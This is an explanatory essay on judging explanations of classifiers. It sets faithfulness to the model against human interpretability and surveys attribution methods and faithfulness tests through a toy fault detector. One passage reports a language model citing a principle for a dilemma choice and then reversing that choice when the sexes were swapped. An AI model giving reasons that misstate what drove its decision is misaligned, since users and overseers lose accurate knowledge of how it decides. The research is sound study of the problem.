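# Human interpretability or faithfulness to the model: the dispute over how to judge explanations of classifiers

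## Classifiers and the explanations given for their decisions

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. For example, it might label a heart rhythm as normal or abnormal, approve or refuse a loan application, or identify the species of a bird in a photograph. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for showing people why a classifier made a particular decision. Researchers have produced dozens of these methods but disagree on how to judge the explanations. Some want an explanation to describe accurately how the model reached its decision, while others want it to help a person understand or act. Many papers do not separate these two demands, although an explanation can meet either one without meeting the other.

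### Why the weights do not explain the decision

Most modern classifiers learn from examples. Training adjusts a set of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs match the labels of the training inputs as closely as possible. The trained model computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class.

The weights of a linear classifier already serve as an explanation. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the input values, $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so an input value with a large weight has a large effect on the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from this case and point out that the same reasoning fails for a deep neural network, because its score, computed through many layers, is a highly non-linear function of the input. How much one pixel matters depends on the other pixels, so no single weight measures its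 importance.

Larger models are harder to explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even that network had 941 weights, and the leading networks of the time had more than ten million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a simpler substitute that people can understand. Any such substitute leaves something out, and much of the dispute is about which omissions are acceptable.

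### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. The most common form is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a point in time) by its importance to the decision. Researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the input. For a time series, Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026) define the attribution in *CoLaX* as one number between 0 and 1 for each time step. They note that most existing methods score single steps or short segments.

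Attribution methods differ in how they compute the scores. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients. Near any given image, a deep network is approximately linear, and the derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel serves as that pixel's weight. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives.

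Occlusion, which needs no derivatives, tests how a classifier's output changes when part of the input is hidden. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one part of an image after another with a grey square and recorded the output each time. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct breed dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, even though lettering on the car produced the strongest response in one of the network's inner layers.

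LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a small stand-in model for a single decision. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. They make many copies of the input with random parts switched off, run the classifier on every copy, and fit a linear model to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of that linear model are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the stand-in $g$ that minimises

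$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the classifier $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is. The first term penalises an explanation that misreports the model and the second an explanation that is hard to read, so both sides of the dispute already appear in this one formula. Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME attributed one decision to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

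Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), takes its scores from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the input features. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

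The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features. Lundberg and Lee give the example of three men who together earn as many dollars as the best quiz score among them. Their scores are 5, 4 and 0. The first man adds 5 dollars if he arrives before the second and 1 if he arrives after, so his share is 3. The second adds 4 if he arrives before the first and nothing otherwise, so his share is 2. The third never adds anything, so his share is 0. The shares add up to the 5 dollars earned.

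Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all depend on a replacement value, which stands in for a part of the input treated as removed. It may be grey for a patch of an image, a count of zero for a word, or an average over the data. The researcher chooses this value, and the choice can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. They also cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Two methods applied to one decision are therefore likely to produce different heatmaps, and researchers need some criterion for choosing between them.

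A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. It describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells the applicant that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. To find such a change, they keep the classifier's weights fixed and search for a new input $x'$ that minimises

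$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pulls the output towards the desired result $y'$, the second keeps $x'$ close to the original $x$, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is near enough to $y'$. The distance $d$ was chosen because it tends to alter few features, and short statements are easier to grasp. For one law student, the search changed only the entrance-exam score. With a score of 34 instead of 39, the predicted grade would have been average. Time series make the search harder. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) explains that neighbouring readings depend on one another, so a change at one moment may require changes at others to keep the series realistic. For example, adding one abrupt artificial peak to a heart recording might change the decision without persuading anyone.

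Prototype explanations justify a decision by resemblance to known cases. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that stores ten typical patches for each class, all from training images. It measures how close each patch of a new image is to the stored ones, converts the distances into similarity scores, and combines the scores into a result for each class. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the similarity score was 3.954 for a stored patch showing the head of that species and 1.447 for one showing the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The classifier uses these comparisons to make its decision, so the explanation is not post-hoc. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, however, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" still need to be tested.

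Written reasons are sentences that a model produces to justify its output. In *e-SNLI* (2018), Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues added human-written explanations to a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and trained models to output an explanation together with the label. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), puts the number of human explanations at about 570,000 and leaves open how to verify that the generated reasons describe the model's actual decision process. The question is still open for large language models, which can write fluent reasons for their own decisions. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues hold that such reasons can be very convincing but of doubtful faithfulness, and still help people act. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that a fluent reason can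 be useful, for instance as a source of hypotheses, but denies that it identifies what produced the decision.

### One decision, two explanations

The two demands can conflict even in a very small classifier. One such classifier monitors a machine through a series of sensor readings and flags a fault when the largest rise between neighbouring readings exceeds 3. Given the series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, it flags a fault because the largest rise, between the third and fourth readings, is 4. There are two explanations of this decision, and each marks the readings it presents as important.

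| Reading | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rise from the reading before | – | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | | | marked | marked | | |
| Explanation B | | | | marked | marked | marked |

Explanation A marks the third and fourth readings, whose difference the classifier used. A gradient method would mark the same pair, because they are the only readings for which a slight change alters the largest rise. Explanation B marks the high stretch, where most people would say the trouble is. But the classifier's decision does not depend on how high the readings are. Raising the third reading from 1 to 2 reduces the largest rise to 3, which no longer exceeds the threshold, so the flag disappears even though none of the readings marked by B has changed.

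Researchers disagree about whether an evaluation should reward A's accuracy about the model or B's match with the viewer's expectation. A will score higher if the marks are compared with the rule, and B will probably score higher if viewers are asked which explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure an explanation's agreement with the model separately from how convincing it is. Wachter and colleagues start from the person affected by the decision, who may want to contest it or get a different result next time. They argue that an explanation can serve those aims without conveying the model's internal logic.

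A lacks more than charm. It marks one low reading and one high one, but doesn't show that the decision depends on the difference between them. A viewer could study A, accept it as accurate, and still be unable to state the rule.

Some evaluations conflate the two properties. To test SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in small problems like the one about the three men, and the answers matched SHAP much better than rival methods. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by humans who understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that conflate the two criteria. The assumption did little harm in that experiment because the participants knew the rule, and people who knew the fault detector's rule would presumably choose A as well. But nobody knows a deep network's rule beforehand, so judging its explanations by their agreement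 with people may favor B.

### Terms

The field's vocabulary hides the disagreement because papers define the same terms differently. Sarpong and Commey treat interpretability as a property of a model, the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure. A survey of medical applications, *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), treats it as a property of an explanation, how understandable the explanation is. The survey reserves "explainability" for the combination of interpretability and fidelity. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) records further definitions that contradict one another, and *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) finds no consensus on whether the two terms differ in meaning.

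The terms for agreement with the model are also unsettled. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "correctness" for what others call faithfulness or fidelity. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), some authors also require fidelity to include completeness, meaning that the explanation captures all the information in the model. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) sorts existing measures by the errors they penalise. Some penalise an explanation only for omitting important features, and others only for marking unimportant ones. An explanation of the fault detector that marked all six readings would pass a test that penalises only omissions, but fail one that penalises marking unimportant features.

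From here on, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, even where an author uses another word for it. Human interpretability covers readability (how easy an explanation is to read), plausibility (how convincing it is, or how closely it matches the reasons people would give) and understanding (what a person can do after seeing explanations, such as predict the model's decisions). An explanation can also have some of these qualities without the others. Explanation B is easy to read and plausible, but a viewer who learns from it that high readings cause flags will wrongly expect the model to flag a machine that runs steadily at 5.

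## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to the model

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For instance, a text generator trained on human-written explanations learns to produce sentences that people would write, but those sentences need not describe how the classifier reached its prediction.

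"Reasoning process" here means only the computation that leads from input to output. The definition doesn't specify what belongs to that process or how to compare one process with another. Researchers have mostly responded by devising their own tests, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underlying those tests, each of which fails for some ordinary classifiers.

### Three assumptions behind the tests

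The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions, and that a single explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The second criterion is easy to apply when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, because a researcher can run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree. For other kinds of explanation, people can try to predict the model's decision from the input and the explanation, without access to the model, a test called forward simulation.

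The fault detector from the previous section shows what is wrong with the assumption. One program could compute every rise between neighbouring readings and compare the largest with 3. Another could go through the series from the start and stop at the first rise above 3. The two programs agree on every possible series. But given the readings 1, 5, 1, 6, the program that looks for the largest rise bases its decision on the third and fourth readings, while the program that stops early uses only the first and second. Under the assumption, a method that described both programs correctly would count as unfaithful.

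Trained networks differ in the same way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap round after 59 as a clock does after 12. Some networks represented each number as an angle on a circle and added the angles. Others took the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and determined which slice of the circle it fell in. The two kinds also differed in their gradients, from which many attribution methods compute their scores. The gradients for the two numbers were almost identical in a midpoint network (99.37% similarity) and much less alike in one that added angles (33.36%).

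McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, reply that both kinds of network carry out one abstract algorithm. They compare it to a graph search, which is the same search whichever data structure the program uses to store its list of nodes. Both papers can be right, because whether two models share a reasoning process depends on how much detail the description keeps, and the model assumption doesn't specify how much that should be. Some attribution researchers settle the question with an axiom. Sarpong and Commey list one called implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for any two models that compute the same function. A method that satisfies it must therefore give the same attributions for both fault-detector programs.

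The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Researchers test for this by altering an input slightly, for instance by adding a constant to every value, and checking whether the explanation stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such checks are better at disproving faithfulness than at establishing it, which would take a very large number of inputs. The checks are also hard to apply to text, since a word cannot change by a small amount.

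If the fault detector uses the largest rise and receives 1, 5, 1, 5.1, the last two readings determine the result, with a rise of 4.1. If the second reading is 5.2 instead, the first two determine it, with a rise of 4.2. The input has barely changed and the detector still raises a flag, but a heatmap that still highlighted the last two readings would now be false. The assumption also fails in the other direction at the threshold, where the output changes but the reasoning doesn't. The series 1, 1, 1, 4 raises no flag and 1, 1, 1, 4.1 does, although the detector performs the same comparison on both. The problem is partly due to the heatmap format, since the sentence "the largest rise exceeded 3" would explain both of the flagged series with two peaks.

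Heatmaps rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Its corollary is that a heatmap can be faithful under certain circumstances. Perturbation tests, which alter the parts marked as important and observe the output, also depend on this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg say explicitly that they do not necessarily endorse the assumption.

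The running example, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, shows that readings do not always contribute independently. Lowering any one of the last three readings to 1 leaves the largest rise at 4, so the flag remains. If the contributions were independent, lowering all three together would also have no effect. Instead, it flattens the series and clears the flag, a joint effect that a single number per reading cannot represent.

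### Outputs, computation and what would change the decision

These failures all occur because "faithful" can refer to the model's outputs, its internal computation, or what would change its decision, and authors often shift between these meanings.

An explanation agrees with the outputs if it yields the same decisions as the model. "Flag any series with a rise above 3" always matches the fault detector's decisions, whichever program is running. But such agreement can leave the reasons for a decision unknown. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, give the example of a classifier that separates pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. It could rely on stripes and gills, or on savanna and river, and its answers on ordinary photographs would look the same. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency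 of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests of written explanations measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining the weights and circuits that connect the explanation with the answer.

Agreement with the internal computation asks more. Explanation A meets this standard in the running example, and explanation B does not.

Identifying the readings the detector compared is different from identifying which changes would clear the flag. The detector compared readings 3 and 4. Raising reading 3 from 1 to 2 clears the flag, but lowering reading 4 alone to 1 does not, because the rise then occurs between readings 4 and 5. An operator who could only set readings back to 1 would have to reset readings 4, 5 and 6, which are the ones explanation B marks. So B misreports the computation but correctly lists the readings that operator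 would need to reset.

Neither heatmap is labelled with the question it answers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, regard this omission as the main reason definitions of faithfulness multiply. A set of highlighted words can mean that the decision depends on those words, or that those words would be enough to support it. A reader cannot judge whether the highlighting is accurate without knowing which claim is meant.

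Jacovi and Goldberg soon reached a similar view in a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restated it as accurate causal information about the decision process. Their test case was a type of text classifier in which a selector picks out some words and passes only those to a predictor, which makes the decision. Researchers had therefore accepted the selected words as faithful by construction.

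However, the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the position of the highlighting, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. The predictor could then use the position and ignore the words. To test whether this was a real possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to predict each classifier's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another. This shows that the pattern carried information the predictors could have used, but doesn't prove that they used it.

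A highlight of this sort would accurately record which words the predictor received, but would still mislead anyone who assumed that the words mattered for their content. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a condition they call alignment, which requires that people's interpretation of the explanation match how the process works. They insist that alignment differs from plausibility, because people need not find the model's grounds convincing as long as they don't mistake them for other grounds.

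### From strict to graded faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that no method will ever be strictly faithful, an ideal they call a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. Different computations must therefore share an explanation, and on some inputs the explanation will not match the computation. Researchers who keep looking for an input on which a method fails will keep finding one, and after enough of these refutations nobody can tell which methods are fit for use.

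For simple models, the argument is weaker than it looks, because an explanation can leave out information and still be true. "The largest rise exceeded 3" omits the individual readings and the order in which the program checked them, yet it is true of every flagged series. The weights of a linear classifier leave out nothing. The argument is stronger when the model is a deep network and the explanation has to be short enough to read. Even then, it shows only that some detail must be lost, and that loss may be harmless. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that nobody knows in advance which models or decisions correspond to concepts that people can read, so the approximation error cannot be ignored.

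They propose grading how faithful a method is instead of judging it either faithful or unfaithful, and they suggest two ways to do it. One is by model and task, since a method might be unreliable for question answering but good enough for judging whether a film review is favourable. The other is by region of the input space, so that a user could trust the explanation of one decision, or of decisions on a group of similar inputs, even though the method fails elsewhere. They ultimately want a formal way to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

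Later researchers have produced graded scores in some number. Rizzo and colleagues treat a model as a chain of steps and suggest

$$\Phi = \sum_i \epsilon_i \phi_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is how much of step $i$ the evidence behind the explanation touches, and $\phi_i$ is how accurately the explanation describes that step. For $\epsilon$ they suggest, for example, the share of the model's parameters involved. They leave $\phi_i$ to be measured differently for each type of explanation, so the formula adds up grades that somebody else still has to award.

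*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a way to score how closely an explanation agrees with a network's internal computation. The explanation is a small causal model, and researchers match its variables to parts of the network. They then intervene on both and compare the results. If a network had learned the fault detector's rule, the small model might contain a variable for the largest rise, and setting the matching part of the network to 2 should clear the flag. The score depends on which interventions the researchers try, how they measure similarity and how they combine the results, and the paper lets all three choices vary with the situation.

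Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, grade explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model on related inputs. They asked 18 language models to classify cases described in words, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer to a neighbouring case, with and without the explanation. The score is

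$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of their errors and scores 0.3. The neighbouring cases came from real datasets and differed from the original in at most two features, which in effect grades explanations by region of the input space, as Jacovi and Goldberg had suggested. The 18 models' scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

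An average like that can hide serious individual failures. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and swerving into four women. It chose to do nothing and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The score also measures only how well an explanation helps predict the model's decisions on similar inputs, so an explanation can score well without describing the computation that produces those decisions.

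Shanklin and colleagues explain why these scores have not converged on one. They rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form,

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\ell(\omega)]$$

Here $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $\omega$ the evaluator compares with the original, $\ell$ scores the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the scores into a grade for the explanation $e$. The eight criteria make these choices differently, and some of them rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. On this view, no further measurement will reveal the right criterion, and an evaluator has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used. American lenders, for instance, must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues find that this setting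 justifies some choices in one bank's proposed procedure and leaves others open.

Jacovi and Goldberg's challenge is half met, because graded measures of faithfulness exist for both outputs and internal computation, but none sets a general threshold for a sufficient score. There is also no agreed standard to check the scores against, since, as *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) observes, the true reasoning process of a complex model is typically unknown. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

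### Right about the model, right about the task

These measures are used to evaluate explanations, not the model. In a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), Camburu warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer. Whether such an argument is correct does not depend on the classifier.

A faithful explanation of a model differs from an accurate account of its subject whenever the model relies on a spurious cue. In an example that Rizzo and colleagues give, an image classifier learns to recognise huskies by the snow around them, so a faithful explanation of its decision marks the snow. An explanation that marked the ears and muzzle would teach people more about dogs but would misrepresent how the classifier made its decision. The snow is the faithful explanation whether the classifier correctly labels a husky or mislabels another dog standing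 in the snow.

Wang and Wang (2022) argue in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that evaluations comparing heatmaps with human annotations misjudge faithfulness. They trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits, so that its weights multiplied by the pixel values gave an exact account of each class score. Then they altered the weight of the top left pixel until that pixel contributed the most to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanation was still exact, but the score on a common metric, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box drawn around the digit, fell from 100% to 0%.

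In their experiment, Wang and Wang raised the scores of all ten classes by the same amount, so the accuracy did not change. The corner pixel therefore contributed most to the score for "7" but did not affect the choice of "7" over "1". The explanation was faithful to the class score, but someone who wanted to know why the classifier chose "7" could fairly object to it.

Faithfulness to the model is also different from identifying causes in the world. Suppose a technician recalibrates the sensor on a healthy machine, the readings jump from 1 to 5, and the detector wrongly flags a fault. "The readings rose by 4 in one step" is still a faithful explanation, because it gives the cause of the flag, even though nothing is wrong with the machine. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causal analysis as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They point out that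 most attribution scores are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

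## How faithfulness is tested and whether the tests agree

A deep network's true reasoning is usually unknown, so researchers test an explanation by altering the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation. The tests differ in what they alter, and the same heatmap can pass one and fail another.

### Removing and keeping parts of the input

Most faithfulness tests are perturbation tests. The researcher ranks the parts of the input by their attribution scores, overwrites them one after another with a replacement value, and records the class score $f$ after each step. Starting with the most important part produces a deletion curve. Its average height over $L$ steps is

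$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{most}}\bigr)$$

where $x^{(k)}_{\text{most}}$ is the input without its $k$ most important parts. If the ranking is accurate, the curve falls quickly, so a low value is good. An insertion curve runs the other way. It starts from an input with everything removed, such as a heavily blurred image, and restores the most important parts first. A good ranking makes this curve rise quickly.

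For text, researchers often use a pair of measures that DeYoung and colleagues introduced. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the probability of the predicted class when the top words are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, write them as

$$\mathrm{Comp} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl[p(x) - p(x \setminus x_q)\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\bigl[p(x) - p(x_q)\bigr]$$

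Here $x_q$ contains only the top $q$% of the words, $x \setminus x_q$ contains the rest, and $Q$ is usually 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

The degradation score compares two orders of removal:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Bigl[f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{least}}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(k)}_{\text{most}}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

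If an explanation ranks the parts of an input faithfully, removing the least important parts first should keep the class score high for a long time, and removing the most important first should lower it immediately. A wide gap between the two score curves is therefore evidence that the explanation is faithful.

All these scores depend on the replacement value. For example, the fault detector flags the series 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 because its largest rise exceeds 3. Explanation A marks the third and fourth readings, where that rise occurs, and explanation B marks the last three.

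| | Replacement value 0 | Replacement value 1 | Replacement value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A's readings | 1, 1, 0, 0, 5, 5: flag | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5: flag | 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5: no flag |
| Delete B's readings | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0: no flag | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1: no flag | 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3: no flag |
| Keep only A's readings | 0, 0, 1, 5, 0, 0: flag | 1, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1: flag | 3, 3, 1, 5, 3, 3: flag |
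| Keep only B's readings | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5: flag | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5: flag | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5: no flag |

An explanation passes the deletion test if deleting the readings it marks clears the flag, and it passes the keep-only test if keeping only those readings preserves the flag. B passes the deletion test with all three values, while A passes only with 3. A passes the keep-only test with all three values, while B fails with 3. B therefore does better on the deletion test, although it misreports the computation, and A does better on the keep-only test.

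B does well on deletion because a low replacement value clears the flag only if it overwrites all three high readings. Any explanation that marks just two readings therefore fails when the replacement value is 0 or 1. A value of 0 even creates a new, larger rise, from 0 to 5.

The degradation score requires a full ranking. Suppose A ranks the readings 4th, 3rd, 5th, 6th, 2nd, 1st, and B ranks them 4th, 5th, 6th, 3rd, 2nd, 1st. A flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0. With a replacement value of 1, the flag remains for three of the six steps when A's most important readings are replaced first and for five when its least important are replaced first, so A scores (5 − 3)/6, or 0.33. B scores (5 − 2)/6, or 0.50. With a replacement value of 3, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.33, so changing the replacement value reverses which one scores higher, even though the formula and the rankings stay the same.

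Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, uses the attribution scores as predictions. Sarpong and Commey define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I \cdot \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is an alteration subtracted from the input and $\phi$ is the attribution. The measure is the average squared difference between the predicted change in output and the actual one. Let $f$ be the largest rise in the series, which is 4. A gradient method gives the third reading a score of −1 and the fourth a score of +1. If the fourth reading drops by 0.5, the attribution predicts that the largest rise will shrink by 0.5, and it does. If the reading drops by 4, the attribution predicts a fall of 4, but the largest rise stays at 4. The squared error is 0 for the small alteration and 16 for the large one. An infidelity score therefore means little without the distribution of alterations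 behind it.

### Inputs unlike anything in the data

The fault detector applies one rule to every series, however odd, but a trained network has learned only from realistic inputs. When a test covers part of a photograph with grey, the class score may drop because the network relied on the covered part, or because its training data included no photographs with grey holes. The off-distribution objection is that a perturbation test cannot separate these two effects.

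Wang and Wang show that this can mislead badly. They tested Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heatmap from the last layers of an image network, by masking pixels in order of importance and measuring how fast the network's performance fell. It fell faster when they masked pixels in a random order, so the test rated random numbers a better explanation than Grad-CAM. This is probably because scattered holes damage the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's order removes one compact region and leaves the rest intact.

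Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed a fix called ROAR (remove and retrain). The researcher computes a heatmap for every training image, masks the top-scoring pixels in each, and trains a new network from scratch on the masked images, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar to the network. If the heatmaps found the informative pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained with randomly chosen pixels masked. Several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test, according to the account in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans. A companion test, keep and retrain, masks everything except the top-scoring pixels, and a good method should let the new network keep most of its accuracy.

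ROAR introduces a new confusion while removing another, because the retrained network is a different model. Suppose a researcher takes the two readings that the fault detector compared and masks them in every series. A new detector could learn to flag any series that starts low and ends high. Its accuracy would barely drop, so an explanation that was exactly right about the original detector would score poorly. The new detector could also learn the class from the position of the mask. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and because it scores a method over a whole dataset, it cannot show whether a particular heatmap is faithful.

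Another repair keeps the original model but replaces the deleted values with realistic ones. ROAD, which *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites as an example, fills the gaps with values consistent with the data instead of a fixed colour. But a realistic filling can restore what the test removed. If real machines jump abruptly from 1 to 5, then any realistic filling of 1, 1, ?, ?, 5, 5 contains such a jump. The flag then remains, and explanation A fails the deletion test even though it marked the right readings.

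SHAP involves the same trade-off. A researcher can replace missing features with fixed or independently drawn values, which may produce impossible inputs, or average over realistic values given the features that are present. With realistic averaging, a feature that the model ignores can receive credit because it helps predict one that the model uses. Sarpong and Commey add that these averages are hard to estimate when there are many features. Every repair still leaves the researcher with choices to make. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists choices that affect results, including the replacement strategy, the size of the removed regions, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one.

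### Scrambling the model and planting the answer

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) changed the model but kept the input fixed. In one check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmap. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing about the real classes. The heatmap should change substantially in both cases because the network no longer makes decisions the same way.

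Some heatmaps barely change when a network is trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network trained this way on handwritten digits, which did no better than chance on new ones. Many methods still produced sensible-looking heatmaps of a zero, presumably because the heatmaps followed the digit's outline, which an edge detector can find without access to the network.

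Reports differ on how many methods pass. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* counts only two that passed fully, while Sarpong and Commey's table lists seven as passing the weight check and guided backpropagation and deconvolution as clear failures. The reports differ partly because it is hard to decide when two heatmaps are different. For some methods, numerical measures showed a difference between heatmaps that looked almost the same to the eye.

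Failing these checks is strong evidence against a method, but passing them proves little. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass both, since new weights would produce different random heatmaps.

Ground-truth tests supply the reference that is otherwise missing. The researcher builds data, usually synthetic, in which a known feature determines the class, trains a classifier on it, and compares the marked parts $M$ with the known parts $G$:

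$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Precision falls when the explanation marks irrelevant parts, and recall falls when it misses relevant ones. For the fault detector, $G$ consists of the third and fourth readings. Explanation A scores 1 on both measures. B has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1/2, so A ranks above B on this test, the reverse of their order on the deletion test.

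The result is valid only if $G$ describes what the model uses. A researcher who wrongly assumed that the detector responds to high readings would put the last three readings in $G$ and give B the perfect scores. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues guard against this in text classification by planting artificial cue words in the training texts, verifying that the trained classifier relies on them, and only then checking whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top.

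A good result with planted cues may not carry over to natural data. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tried to build ground-truth heatmaps from images generated by rules. They succeeded only for very simple models, and the results did not indicate how the same methods and tests behaved on more complex ones.

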